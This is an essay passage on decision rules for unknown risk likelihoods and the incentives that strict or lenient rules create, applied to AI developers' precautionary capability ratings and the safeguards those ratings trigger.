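Choices that are permissible one at a time can also be foolish together, as the philosopher Adam Elga has argued. Suppose one contract pays 15 if an attack occurs and costs 10 if it does not, and a second contract has the reverse terms. Together they guarantee a profit of 5. But each alone could have an expected value anywhere from −10 to 15, so a committee that considers them separately may decline both.

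The committee can avoid that mistake by considering the contracts together, since accepting both is better than declining both at every probability. Wide ranges also leave fewer options open than the objection implies. A safeguard that costs more than 100 is never worth buying, however likely the loss is, and the cheaper of two safeguards with the same effect is always better. To choose among the remaining options, the organisation needs a tie-breaker, such as minimax regret or a strict threshold rule, and should write it down in advance. Otherwise I think the objection succeeds, because anyone could cite an unknown entry to justify whichever remaining option they prefer.

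### What strict and lenient rules reward

A rule for handling unknowns also changes what people enter in the register. Suppose a team pays for safeguards from its own budget. If an unknown likelihood triggers the safeguard, the team can save 30 by entering an unsupported 10% instead, so the rule rewards false precision. If a more lenient rule requires no safeguard while the likelihood is unknown, the team has a financial reason not to investigate, because a study would cost 5 and might show that it has to pay for the safeguard too.

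The two problems have different remedies. A team gains from false precision only if reviewers accept its 10% estimate without evidence. The earlier rule requires evidence for each level a rating excludes, so an unsupported 10% is treated as 0–100% and triggers the same safeguard as a rating of "unknown". Reviewers outside the team should judge whether the estimate is supported, because the team has money at stake.

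The incentive not to look disappears if an unknown level triggers safeguards that good evidence can remove, as Anthropic proposed for Opus 4. The team would then pay 5 for a study if it had more than a one in six chance of avoiding the safeguards' cost of 30. A team that expects bad news would still skip the study, but this does less damage because the safeguards are already in place. "Not yet assessed" should have a default at least as strict as "unknown after assessment", or teams will postpone the assessment.

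A strict rule that can be lifted still pushes a developer to find reassuring evidence, and the developer could run several tests and report only the mildest result. It should therefore publish in advance which results would exclude a level, as OpenAI partly did by requiring a model to pass three tests before it became a candidate for High. A developer can also avoid a strict rule by leaving the next level undefined, and even an honest register would not reveal this.

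Precautionary ratings may lose their meaning if every new model gets one. By August 2026, OpenAI was treating even routine updates of its GPT-5.6 models as High in both biology and cyber security. A customer can't use that label to tell which of two models is more dangerous, but it still determines which safeguards apply. Once those safeguards exist, the next precaution is easier to take, so developers have less reason to hide an unknown level by recording a low guess.
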